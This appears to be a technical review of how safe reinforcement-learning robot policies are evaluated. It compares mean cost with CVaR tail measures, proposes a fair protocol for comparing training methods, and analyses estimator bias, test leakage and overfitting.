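In the Guarded Maze, SAC-Lagrangian met its limit on mean cost and took the route with the worse tail. Whether that counts against it depends on what the evaluator wants to decide. A tail measure can support three different verdicts:

- a policy is safe enough to use;
- one policy is safer than another;
- one training method is better than another.

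The charge of unfairness has little force against a decision about using a policy, and a good deal against a comparison of training methods.

### Deciding whether to use a policy

A bad episode does the same harm to the people in a flat however the developer trained the robot. Banks face a similar question when they check forecasts of their losses. Davis (2014), in *Verification of Internal Risk Measure Estimates*, adopts the statistician Philip Dawid's principle that a forecasting system should be judged only by its forecasts and the actual outcomes, not by the algorithm that produced the forecasts. Applied to robots, this principle means judging a policy by its recorded episodes and ignoring its training objective.

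Davis also distinguishes the risk measures that regulators impose on every bank from those that a trading desk uses to watch its own positions. A deployment test resembles the regulators' measures because it applies to every developer, whichever objective they choose to train on.

This reply leaves two complaints unanswered, the first about timing. If the evaluator announces a tail limit only after training has finished, the developer has wasted money and can reasonably ask for time to retrain. That is a fair complaint about the evaluator, but it doesn't make the robot any safer to live with.

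The other complaint is about the size of the limit. Safety-Gymnasium's budget of 25 is a limit on mean cost, and Tetteh and Fleming apply the same number to CVaR. Since CVaR is never below the mean, keeping the same number makes the standard stricter. A policy whose worst tenth of episodes averages 30 fails at a limit of 25 but would pass at 40. For a speed-limited robot, a cost of 25 means speeding for 2.5% of a full episode. An evaluator who applies that limit to bad runs should have a reason beyond its use as the limit for the average.

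### Deciding which of two policies is safer

Suppose policy A costs 8 in every episode. Policy B costs 0 in 95 episodes out of 100 and 100 in the other five.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Safer by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 5 | B |
| CVaR (α = 0.1) | 8 | 50 | A |
| Share of episodes above 25 | 0% | 5% | A |
| Maximum | 8 | 100 | A |

Both policies meet a mean budget of 25, but only A is tail-safe at 25. Of B's worst ten episodes, five have a cost of 100 and five have a cost of 0, so the CVaR over those ten is 50. For any α of at least 0.05, B's CVaR is 5/α, so A looks safer when α is below 0.625 and B looks safer when it is above.

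Either ranking can be right, depending on what kind of harm the cost represents. Over 1,000 episodes, A's total cost is 8,000 and B's is 5,000. If a scrape does the same harm whenever it happens, only the total matters and B is better. If harm escalates within an episode, or if it matters that a few households bear all of it, A is better. Knowing how the developers trained A and B would not help us choose between the rankings.

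Sometimes the mean and CVaR cannot disagree about which policy is better. Both are averages of quantiles, so if one policy's cost is no higher than the other's at every quantile, its mean and its CVaR at any α are no higher either. An evaluator can check for this by sorting 100 recorded costs for each policy from lowest to highest and comparing them position by position. B's costs are lower than A's in the first 95 positions and higher in the last five, so the mean and CVaR could rank the two policies differently.

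Two policies' cost curves can cross even when one policy is better on both mean cost and CVaR. For example, a policy that costs 2 in every episode costs more than B at 95 positions on the curves, but it has a lower mean and a lower CVaR at every α.

The same check covers a wider family of measures. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) notes that roboticists mostly use expected cost or the worst case, and argues that they should instead choose measures that satisfy a set of axioms. Measures that satisfy these axioms, called distortion risk metrics, are weighted averages of the cost quantiles, with weights that never decrease as cost rises. If one policy's cost is no higher than another's at every quantile, none of these metrics can rank it as the riskier.

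Reversals also occur in measured results. On PointGoal2, ranking Tetteh and Fleming's three methods by tail reverses their order by mean.

| Method on PointGoal2 | Return | Mean cost | CVaR (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | −0.2 | 55 | 475 |
| OQ-SAC | 4.6 | 58 | 358 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5.5 | 90 | 297 |

With three training runs per method, the gap between 55 and 58 could easily be chance. All three methods exceed both budgets, so the ranking is of little use to anyone choosing a robot. But a reader who saw only the mean costs would pick SAC-Lagrangian as the safest, even though its worst episodes had the highest costs.

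### Deciding which training method is better

When we compare methods to learn what each can do, it matters what each was instructed to do. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) illustrates the problem with 100,000 simulated daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and always forecast the true mean. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The table gives their average errors, so lower is better. Relative error is the size of the error divided by the forecast.

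| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Statistician who knows the score in advance | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The pessimist, who knew nothing, narrowly beat the statistician on absolute error, and the optimist won on relative error. The statistician lost because nobody had said which number to report. In the last row, the statistician has the same knowledge but also knows in advance which score will be used, and changes the forecast to suit it. The best forecast for absolute error is the median, which in this simulation is 0.455 times the mean, while the best for relative error is 2.366 times the mean.

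Gneiting concludes that an evaluator must either disclose the scoring rule beforehand or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or a particular quantile, and use a score that suits it. In a contest that scores several quantities, entrants should be allowed to submit a different forecast for each.

An algorithm that constrains mean cost is not trained on the tail measure used to judge it. With a mean budget of 25, its best policy is the one with the highest return among all those whose cost averages 25 or less, and its objective gives no credit for trading return for a better tail. A high CVaR may therefore give no indication of whether the algorithm could have produced a safer policy.

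This defense covers only policies that stayed within the limit they were given, and SAC-Lagrangian exceeded its limit on HalfCheetah. The defense fits SAC-Lagrangian better on PointPush1, where the policy had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76 in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, though its return was zero.

Gneiting also proves that CVaR is not "elicitable", which means that no rule for scoring a single forecast against a single outcome will, on average, reliably favor the forecaster who reports the true CVaR. This doesn't rule out CVaR as a fair standard for robot policies, because a robot evaluator measures a policy's runs instead of scoring a forecast. Davis describes a debate in finance over whether anyone can properly check such a measure against real outcomes. The difficulty Davis raises is that each day's market has its own distribution of returns and yields only one outcome from it. A simulator,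 by contrast, can run the same policy hundreds of times under the same conditions, so the evaluator can average the worst runs directly.

### Lower internal cost targets

A developer who knows about the tail test in advance can keep the same algorithm. The simplest response is to lower the limit on mean cost used in training and leave the evaluation budget unchanged. A mean cost of αd would guarantee tail safety, but a looser limit may be enough in practice.

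Tetteh and Fleming tried this with SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on two locomotion tasks, using targets of 25, 10 and 5. For each method, they report the tail-safe policy with the highest return. The last column shows results for their own OQ-SAC, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian return | OQ-SAC return |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,693 (target 10) | no tail-safe policy | 2,868 |
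| Hopper | 1,000 (target 5) | 1,319 (target 5) | 877 |

With a lower target, SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe on both Hopper and HalfCheetah, and PPO-Lagrangian did so on Hopper. On Hopper, both also had higher returns than OQ-SAC. On HalfCheetah, the tail-safe SAC-Lagrangian had about 60% of OQ-SAC's return. Each setting had a single training run, which is weak evidence when results vary widely between runs. SAC-Lagrangian's return on HalfCheetah had a standard deviation of 2,757 across three runs at the usual target. Tetteh and Fleming say that the test does not establish reliability.

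It is still enough to change how to interpret Tetteh and Fleming's main comparison. They trained the two expected-cost methods only at a target of 25, but chose OQ-SAC's multiplier λ separately for each locomotion task, trying seven values on HalfCheetah. Part of OQ-SAC's advantage could come from this extra tuning.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* tests lower targets on a larger scale, with five training runs per setting. It reports results at several targets on the same Safety-Gymnasium tasks for an agent with an ordinary constraint on mean cost.

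| Task | Return, target 25 | Mean cost, target 25 | Return, target 5 | Mean cost, target 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 28.5 | 26.2 | 26.8 | 4.2 |
| CarGoal1 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 35.5 | 5.6 |
| PointButton1 | 21.4 | 29.8 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| CarGoal2 | 21.1 | 29.7 | 0.7 | 9.9 |
| PointGoal2 | 14.4 | 21.0 | −0.4 | 15.4 |

On PointGoal1, the lower target reduced the mean cost by 84% and the return by only 6%. The paper gives no CVaR for this agent, but with a mean cost of 4.2, its CVaR at α = 0.1 can be at most 42. The high-return policies that Tetteh and Fleming tested on PointGoal1 had CVaRs of 110 to 134. The agent with the lower target trained for three times as long as theirs and had a distributional critic, although its constraint was on the mean. An expected-cost method can evidently do much better on this task than their baselines did, so any verdict on expected-cost training depends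 on which version is tested.

With the lower target, return on PointGoal2 and CarGoal2 fell to about zero, and the mean cost on PointGoal2 was still three times the target. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tuned the cost budget of every baseline, including WCSAC, and also found that too low a budget can hurt performance without improving safety.

Lowering the cost target can also fail for methods that try to keep every episode within budget. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* retrained a PPO version of Sauté RL with a budget of 5 instead of 25. Mean cost fell on all 22 tasks but stayed above 5 on all 16 navigation tasks, and return was mostly the same or lower. On CarGoal1, return dropped from 9.6 to 3.7.

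### What a table of means leaves out

Developers of policies trained on tail risk can make the opposite complaint, that their policies are judged by average cost. These policies give up return to avoid bad episodes, but most benchmarks report only the lower return and not the improvement in the worst episodes. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) trains each policy for 500 million steps, runs it for 128 episodes and counts it as safe if the average cost is below 25. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* says the usual practice for Safety-Gymnasium is to check that mean cost is under 25 and then rank policies by return.

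The same paper shows what this rule can hide. Two of its agents differ only in their constraint. One limits mean cost, while the other limits the average amount by which an episode's cost exceeds the budget. With a budget of 25, an episode cost of 20 counts as 0 and a cost of 60 counts as 35. The results below are for CarGoal1 with that budget, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Constraint | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes | CVaR (α = 0.1) |
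|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 | 54 to 118 |
| Excess over budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 | at most 26 |

Under the usual rule both agents pass, and the mean-constrained one has a return 6.7 points higher. But its worst tenth of episodes are all among the 32.6% that went over budget, so they average at least 53.6, more than twice the limit of 25. For the other agent, the 0.7% of episodes over budget average 33.3 and the rest of the worst tenth are at or below 25, so its CVaR cannot exceed 25.6. It is probably well below that, because it would reach 25.6 only if almost every episode in the worst tenth were exactly at the limit.

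So the complaint is justified, because the ranking shows an 18% loss of return but not the safety gained in exchange. It is harder to say whether the trade was worthwhile. On the same task, the ordinary mean-constrained agent with a target of 5 had a return of 35.5 and a mean cost of 5.6. That mean implies that at most 22% of its episodes cost more than 25, and the true share may be far smaller. If that agent is tail-safe, lowering the target would have achieved the same safety with a loss of only about one point of return. The paper doesn't report that agent's tail, so it can't settle the question.

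Training on tail risk does not always hurt a policy in mean-only rankings, either. The paper's main algorithm, UCP, also penalizes only the excess over budget, and under the usual mean-only rule it beat every outside baseline on all 16 navigation tasks. Part of its advantage came from its distributional critic and its way of learning from ten steps at a time, which the baselines lacked.

These benchmarks could report the tail with almost no extra work. *CRAX* already records 128 complete episodes for each final policy, and the CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average cost of the worst 10% of them, or 12.8 episodes.

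### A fair way to compare methods

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats tuning as part of a method and considers a comparison fair when every algorithm has a comparable opportunity to do well, even if their settings differ. It asks researchers to state the range of settings they searched for each algorithm, whether all methods used the same validation scenarios, and whether the final results reuse validation runs. For safe reinforcement learning, it adds that researchers should not choose settings by reward alone.

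Together with Gneiting's demand for advance notice, this gives a workable protocol:

1. Before training starts, announce how the test counts cost, which measure it uses, the tail fraction α and the budget d.
2. Let each method tune whatever it has. An expected-cost method can lower its internal target, and a tail method can change λ or the α it trains on. Give every method the same number of trial runs.
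3. For each method, keep the setting with the highest return among those whose CVaR on validation scenes is within d. If there is none, record that the method failed.
4. Retrain at the chosen setting with fresh random seeds and test on scenes that played no part in the tuning.
5. Report return, mean cost and CVaR for every training run, because a tail average from a few episodes is noisy.

If the evaluator also wants to rank methods by mean cost, they should allow each method a different policy for that ranking, as in Gneiting's contests.

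None of the comparisons described so far follows all five steps. Tetteh and Fleming came closest to the second step when they tested lower targets, but they used one seed and three targets, and they chose the best target using the same 100 episodes they report. McCarthy and colleagues did not try lower targets for SAC-Lagrangian.

Expected-cost training can still fail under a protocol like this. In the Guarded Maze with a guard in 10% of episodes, no limit on mean cost makes it best to always take the long route. If the developer knew the tail standard in advance and could choose any target, it is fair to count that failure against the method.

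## Why might training on the tail overfit the training scenes?

A developer who trains on the evaluator's CVaR uses the evaluator's formula, but the formula contains no information about the evaluator's scenes. If a good CVaR fails to carry over to new flats, there are three likely causes:

- A few training scenes drive the updates, and the policy learns their quirks.
- The developer chooses a checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training) or a setting by its CVaR on the test scenes. This need not make the policy worse, but it makes the score too good.
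- Test scenes enter training. A low CVaR may then show only that the policy has memorized them.

The only overfitting risk specific to tail training is that a few high-loss scenes strongly influence the policy. A developer can just as easily select a mean-trained policy by its CVaR or let test scenes leak into its training.

### Ten scenes out of 200

Suppose a training set has 200 scenes, the policy has a fixed cost in each, and α = 0.05. CVaR is then the average cost of the ten highest-cost scenes. Each of these has a weight of 1/10, compared with 1/200 in the mean, and the other 190 have no weight. In general, with n scenes, a tail scene has a weight of 1/(αn) instead of 1/n, so its quirks affect the safety update 1/α times as strongly as they would under the mean.

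A policy can perform better in those ten scenes by learning something general, such as slowing down near furniture, or something specific, such as turning left at a certain red sofa. The training objective rewards both equally.

*DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) illustrates overfitting to particular training scenes with a small maze. The agent sees only the tiles next to it, and blue tiles lead to the goal. If it can recognize a training maze from its first view, it can head for where it remembers the goal being and ignore the blue tiles. An agent that does this is likely to take the wrong route in a new maze with the same first view.

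Garcin and colleagues also looked for this kind of recognition in Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. After ordinary training to maximize mean return on 200 levels, a simple classifier could identify the current level from the network's internal activity 49% of the time, versus 0.5% for guessing. Memorization therefore does not require a tail objective, but a tail objective could make it easier, since a policy has to memorize only ten scenes to lower its CVaR.

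The ten scenes change during training, however. When the policy improves in one, another takes its place, so training may eventually cover many scenes. The risk of overfitting also depends on the number of scenes. At α = 0.05, the tail of Zhang and colleagues' 150,000 household scenes would contain 7,500. If every episode has a new layout, there is no fixed set to memorize. The updates are still noisy, but the noise differs in every batch, so it does not fit the policy to any particular scene.

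### Why a sample understates CVaR

On average, a finite sample gives too low a CVaR, even for a policy that has never seen the scenes. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the sample average of ν + (C − ν)₊/α is correct on average for any fixed threshold ν. But the estimator uses the ν that gives the lowest value on the sample, and that value can't be higher than the one at the true VaR. The estimate's average therefore can't exceed the true CVaR. *Stochastic approximation of CVaR-based variational inequalities* (2020) notes that the estimate is biased but converges to the true value as the sample grows.

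The 90/10 policy shows the bias. A test of 100 episodes contains ten costly ones on average, but the number varies. With eight, the ten worst episodes average 80. With twelve, they still average 100. The estimate can therefore be too low but never too high, and it averages about 88 instead of 100.

The bias is smaller when costs vary smoothly. If costs follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 3.30m, and estimates from 100 episodes average 3.26m.

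Random error matters more in this case. A proof in *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) gives its size for large samples:

variance of the CVaR estimate ≈ Var((C − VaR)₊) / (α²n).

For exponential costs, the excess over VaR is zero in 90% of episodes and exponentially distributed with mean m in the rest. Its variance is α(2 − α)m² = 0.19m². Dividing this by α²n, which is 1 when n = 100, gives the variance of the CVaR estimate. The standard error of CVaR is therefore √0.19 × m, or 0.44m, compared with 0.10m for the mean.

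The table compares this with a heavier-tailed distribution that has the same mean, where the chance of a cost above x is (1 + x/2m)⁻³. A cost above 10m is about 100 times as likely under this distribution as under the exponential.

| Cost distribution | True CVaR | Standard error of the mean | Standard error of CVaR | Relative error, mean | Relative error, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3.30m | 0.10m | 0.44m | 10% | 13% |
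| Heavier tail | 4.46m | 0.17m | 1.35m | 17% | 30% |

The heavier tail increases both errors, but it increases the error in CVaR more. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) points out that the usual confidence intervals for CVaR require a finite variance, which some heavy-tailed distributions lack. Robot episodes with a time limit have a maximum cost, so their variance is finite. But if the maximum is 1,000 and the budget is 25, rare, very costly episodes can dominate the tail, and 100 test episodes may contain none of them.

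*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for lighter tails, the chance of greatly overestimating CVaR falls exponentially as the sample grows. The bound doesn't cover underestimates, which matter more to an evaluator because they can let an unsafe policy pass.

More data does not always help a policy trained on an extreme tail. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) trained financial hedging policies on the worst 0.1% of simulated losses, using 50,000 to 400,000 simulated price paths, so the tail contained 50 to 400 paths. Larger training sets did not systematically improve the results. In a heavy-tailed test, policies trained with a fitted extreme-value curve had smaller errors at every sample size than those trained on the plain tail average.

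### Picking the best of ten checkpoints

Selection makes these random errors one-sided. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and the developer tests each on its own 100 episodes and keeps the one with the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true value.

For exponential costs, choosing the best-scoring of ten checkpoints makes CVaR look about 20% better than it is (1.54 standard errors of 13% each) and the mean about 15% better (1.54 standard errors of 10% each). If all ten checkpoints have a true CVaR of 30, the best score averages about 24, so the chosen policy seems to meet a budget of 25 even though it is no safer than the other nine.

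The relative difference between the two measures is modest, so selecting by mean cost is not safe either. The difference is larger in units of cost, at about 0.67m for CVaR and 0.15m for the mean. Heavier tails widen the difference further. The bell curve describes the best of ten less well when tails are heavier, but the relative error of CVaR is nearly twice that of the mean.

The best scores overstate performance more when the search covers more candidates. With 100 equally good candidates, the best CVaR looks about 33% too low and the best mean looks about 25% too low. With ten checkpoints and 1,000 test episodes for each, these errors fall to about 6% for CVaR and 5% for the mean.

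Real checkpoints usually share test scenes and resemble each other, so their errors are partly correlated, and choosing the highest scorer overstates its performance less than it would if the errors were independent. Some checkpoints may also be better than others, in which case part of the improvement is real, but the developer can't tell how much from the scores used for selection. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends separate scenarios for training, validation and final testing, and says that new random seeds alone are not enough.

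### When test scenes enter training

A developer can spoil a tail score by training on just a few of the test scenes, and it is natural to add the scenes with the worst failures to the training set. Suppose a policy has a cost of 50 in each of ten test scenes and 4 in each of the other 190. At α = 0.05 its CVaR is 50, and its mean cost is 6.3. The developer then adds the ten bad scenes to the training set, and the policy memorizes them well enough to incur no cost there.

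| | Mean cost | CVaR (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Test scenes, before | 6.3 | 50 |
| Test scenes, after | 3.8 | 4 |
| New scenes, after | 6.3 | 50 |

The leak involves only 5% of the test scenes, but it lowers the measured mean by 40% and the measured CVaR by 92%, even though the policy is as dangerous as before in a new flat. If the policy had learned something general from the ten failures, it would also do better in new scenes, but we can't tell from the old test whether it did.

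Near-copies of training scenes can have the same effect. A household robot might be tested in a flat it trained in, with only its starting position changed or the furniture moved slightly. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo guarded against the equivalent problem on roads. They put all recordings from one vehicle on one day in the same part of the data, so that no drive appeared in both training and testing.

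Information can also leak through a tool that selects scenes. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how difficult a driving situation is, using data collected more than six months before the driving policy's training recordings. They tested the policy on recordings from a separate period.

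### What learning theory guarantees

Learning theory asks how well a policy chosen on a sample of scenes will do on new ones from the same source. Mulumudi and colleagues study the excess risk, which is how much higher the chosen policy's true CVaR is than that of the best policy available. For Mulumudi and colleagues, the policy is whichever one has the lowest CVaR on n independent examples. Leaving out a term for the confidence level, they prove that

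excess risk ≤ (K/α) × (v log n / n)^(λ/(1+λ)).

Here v measures how flexible the set of candidate policies is, and K is a constant that depends on the losses. The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes the tail. A value of 1 means the variance is finite, and smaller values allow heavier tails.

Going from the mean (α = 1) to α = 0.1 multiplies this bound by ten. Ignoring the logarithm, bringing it back down takes about 100 times as many scenes if λ = 1, where the exponent is 1/2, and about 1,000 times as many if λ = 1/2, where the exponent is 1/3. Mulumudi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no learning method can improve on this rate in the worst case without stronger assumptions.

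At α = 0.1, the standard error of the tail estimate is at worst about ten times that of the mean, when nearly all the variation lies in the tail. For exponential costs, it was 4.4 times.

A maximum possible loss is one such stronger assumption, and robot episodes with a time limit satisfy it. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, use it to prove a bound for policies drawn from a learned probability distribution. The main error term has the order

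√(measured CVaR × complexity / (αn)).

The complexity grows as training moves that distribution away from the one chosen before the developer saw any data. Because α is now inside the square root with n, a tail fraction of 0.1 requires about ten times as much data as the mean does, not 100 times. The term also shrinks when the measured CVaR is small.

A policy that has memorized its training flats can have a measured CVaR of zero, but memorizing takes it far from the starting distribution. The bound accounts for this with another term, 5.4 × complexity / (αn), which remains even when the measured CVaR is zero.

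That term makes the guarantee useless for small scene sets. With 200 scenes, α = 0.1, a maximum cost of 1,000 and 90% confidence, the term would be about 1,460, more than the maximum cost, even if the scenes had no influence on the policy. With 150,000 scenes it would be about 2, but a complexity of 1,000, which would not be unusual for a large neural network, would raise it to about 360.

*Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024) gives a generalization bound for models trained on a sample of tasks, which resemble scenes more closely than single examples do. At a tail fraction of 0.1, one term in the bound is nine times the largest possible loss, however many tasks there are. The bound therefore can't show that a model trained on such a small tail will generalize.

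### When the policy changes the data

The bounds from Mulumudi and colleagues and from Mhammedi and colleagues assume that the examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. In reinforcement learning, the distribution of episodes depends on the policy, as Tetteh and Fleming explain, so each policy update changes the data.

The theory can still apply when a developer chooses among finished policies. If the developer runs each policy on the same randomly drawn scenes, the scenes are the independent examples and the cost is a function of the policy and the scene. Training, by contrast, estimates the tail from episodes that recent policies produced, and it may stop far from the policy with the lowest CVaR.

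Mulumudi and colleagues also cover examples that depend on one another, but they have to replace n with roughly n/log n. Their proof requires the data-generating process to stay statistically the same over time, which it doesn't while a policy is learning. Repeated runs can also make n look larger than it is. A million episodes in 200 flats provide a lot of information about those flats, but n is still 200 for generalization to new flats.

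### When one scene changes the choice

CVaR can also make the choice between two policies unstable. Suppose a developer compares policies A and B on 200 scenes at α = 0.05. A's loss is 20 in each of its ten worst scenes and B's is 22, so A has the lower CVaR. If the developer swaps one easy scene for one where A's loss is 60 and B's is 22, A's CVaR rises to (60 + 9 × 20)/10 = 24 while B's stays at 22, and the developer picks B. The swap raises A's mean loss by at most 0.3.

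Mulumudi and colleagues prove that more data removes this instability only slowly when losses are heavy-tailed. They construct two candidates with different true CVaRs, whose losses have a finite mean but infinite variance. With n observations, the chance that a single one can reverse the choice falls no faster than about n^(1−p), where p, between 1 and 2, is the highest finite moment of the loss distribution. For p = 1.5, a hundred times as much data cuts the chance at most about tenfold, ignoring logarithms. A time limit on robot episodes rules out infinite variance, so the result is a warning about small samples, but it doesn't predict how often a choice will flip.

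The threshold ν can also be unstable. If few episodes have costs near VaR, a tiny change in the data can shift VaR a lot. In a batch of 100 episodes from the 90/10 policy, VaR is 0 with ten costly episodes and 100 with eleven, so one extra costly episode is enough to switch off the safety gradient.

### Hard scenes as regularization

Extra weight on hard scenes can also reduce overfitting. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) trains a model to minimize its worst average loss over slight reweightings of the examples. This penalizes the variance of the loss as well as its average, and it improved test performance on several classification problems. CVaR's dual form also takes the worst case over reweightings, but it allows much larger ones. Duchi and Namkoong's method allows less reweighting as the sample grows, while CVaR at α = 0.05 allows weights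 up to 20 times the normal one at any sample size.

Garcin and colleagues explain how the choice of training scenes can discourage memorization. They compared uniform sampling of game levels with a method that favors levels whose returns the critic predicts badly. If two levels look alike but lead to different returns, a critic can predict both accurately only by telling them apart. Favoring badly predicted levels therefore reduces training on levels the network has memorized. With this method, the classifier's accuracy fell from 49% to 35%, and the generalization gap narrowed.

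A CVaR constraint might help in a similar way, since its safety update leaves out scenes the policy already handles without cost. But it selects scenes by cost rather than by prediction error, so a flat where the robot crashes stays in the tail even if the critic has memorized that flat and predicts the crash perfectly.

A smaller gap also doesn't guarantee a better policy. When Garcin and colleagues directly favored levels that were hard for the classifier to identify, the classifier's accuracy fell to 19% and the gap was the smallest, but test scores were the worst. In three of the 16 games, favoring poorly predicted levels did not beat uniform sampling on new levels. They examined one of the three and attributed the problem to a training mix that had become too different from the real one. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*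 (2023) adds that the number of training levels limits what such sampling can achieve.

The driving studies had far more scenes. Bronstein and colleagues had over five million ten-second recordings. They trained on only 10% of the data, favoring difficult recordings, and reduced collisions by 15% on a test set with the normal mix of traffic. They scored difficulty by the simulated failures of other driving systems, so a scene did not count as hard merely because the policy in training had failed there by chance.

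Every method Lu and colleagues tested did best when trained on the hardest 10% of recordings, about 400,000. When trained on the hardest 1%, about 40,000, a policy that only imitated human drivers did much worse, but their own method, which combined imitation with reinforcement learning, still did well. Both studies used tens or hundreds of thousands of hard scenes, rather than ten.

A developer with few hard scenes could generate more. *Gen-DFL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a generative model to produce possible outcomes for planning problems. In a portfolio task, training on the worst half of outcomes led to better decisions in the tail than training on the average, and generating more samples improved the results. Generated scenes help only to the extent that the generator reproduces the real tail, and a generator trained on ten hard flats may mostly produce variations on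 those ten.

Weighting hard examples also may not regularize a large network enough. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) tested worst-group training on text and image classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The networks could fit the training data perfectly, which brought both average and worst-group training loss close to zero, but they still did badly on some groups in new data. Adding a stronger penalty on large network weights to worst-group training, or stopping it early, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

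## Do tail-trained policies overfit in practice, and what guards against it?

A direct test would use the same algorithm to train some policies on mean cost and others on CVaR, with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 training scenes for each objective. It would then compare each policy's CVaR on its training scenes with its CVaR on new ones. If the CVaR-trained policies had a larger generalization gap, and the difference between the groups shrank with more scenes, tail training would be the likely cause of the extra overfitting. We know of no such experiment. The available evidence comes from studies that each use part of this design.

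### Training on the worst tenth of episodes

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018), an early study, comes closest to testing directly whether tail-trained policies overfit. It compares ordinary training with EPOpt, which updates the policy on the 10% of episodes with the lowest reward. The study used six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and varied physical properties such as mass and friction. The table shows the share of test episodes that reached the goal, averaged over the tasks, for the simpler of the study's two network designs.

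| Base algorithm | Episodes used for updates | Success, conditions like those in training | Success, different conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | All | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| PPO | Worst 10% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| A2C | All | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| A2C | Worst 10% | 7.7% | 2.4% |

With PPO, training on the worst episodes (EPOpt) helped whether or not conditions changed. PPO with and without EPOpt kept about 70% of its success rate when conditions changed, so the tail-trained policies were no more brittle. The gain came from three tasks, and EPOpt did worse than plain PPO on the other three. With A2C, EPOpt usually failed even when physical properties never changed, which suggests it failed to learn rather than overfit.

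This is weak evidence about CVaR training. EPOpt ran for 15,000 episodes in batches of 100 and used every episode in the first 100 batches, so only the last third of training concentrated on the tail. It also applies an ordinary policy gradient to the worst episodes, a shortcut that Tamar and colleagues showed can push the policy in the wrong direction. When Packer and colleagues varied the physics during training, they drew new values for every episode, so the policy had no fixed set of conditions to memorize.

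### Policies trained on the mean also fail in new scenes

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents to maximize mean reward and counted catastrophes in new environments. One task was a five-by-five grid with a goal and a square of lava. After training on 1,000 grids, a standard agent still walked into lava in some new ones. The other task was a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over lava to reach a coin. Agents trained on 10 to 200 levels, and those with a small training set could play it perfectly and still fall into lava on new levels.

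An agent that never touches lava in its training levels has a CVaR of zero there, whatever its objective. A CVaR constraint could therefore change what the agent learns only while it is still failing on some of those levels.

In the grid, Kenton and colleagues reduced catastrophes by averaging nine networks and by adding a classifier that blocked dangerous moves. In CoinRun, where the fatal jump comes several steps before the fall, averaging five networks made no significant difference. Disagreement among the five networks helped predict a fall one step ahead, but mainly when the agents had trained on few levels.

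*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found substantial overfitting on the full CoinRun game with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and noticeable overfitting even with 16,000. Agents did best when every episode had a new level. Zhang and colleagues' 150,000 household scenes seem ample by comparison, but the tenth with the highest cost contains only 15,000. The tasks are so different that this comparison is at most a rough guide.

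### The household robot under changed conditions

Zhang and colleagues also trained their robot in single rooms without the benchmark's special hazards. In object-finding, its mean cost was 5.01, compared with 1.85 after training on the full scene set, and its success rate was 64.5% instead of 86.5%. Both robots trained on mean cost, so the difference comes from the scenes. But the experiment removed variety and hazards together, and a robot trained in one room may also be bad at moving between rooms, so the results can't show which of these mattered most.

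In another test, they changed the appearance of the scenes without retraining the robot. The table shows mean cost.

| Change at test time | Finding an object | Picking up an object | Finding and picking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.85 | 0.37 | 8.98 |
| Colors | 3.10 | 1.82 | 15.34 |
| Lighting | 2.49 | 0.69 | 8.52 |
| Materials | 2.98 | 0.64 | 8.24 |
| All three | 3.21 | 0.41 | 12.50 |

In object-finding, success fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points, but every change raised the mean cost above the budget of about 2.3. CVaR is never below the mean, so the robot was not tail-safe at that budget under any of the changes.

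Some of the other differences may come from a few bad episodes. Changing only the colors increased violations during object pickup more than changing everything did, which is hard to explain otherwise. The rise from an average of 0.37 to 1.82 violations per scene amounts to about 250 extra violations over 171 scenes. A single 600-step episode in which the robot scraped against a counter for less than half the steps could account for all of them.

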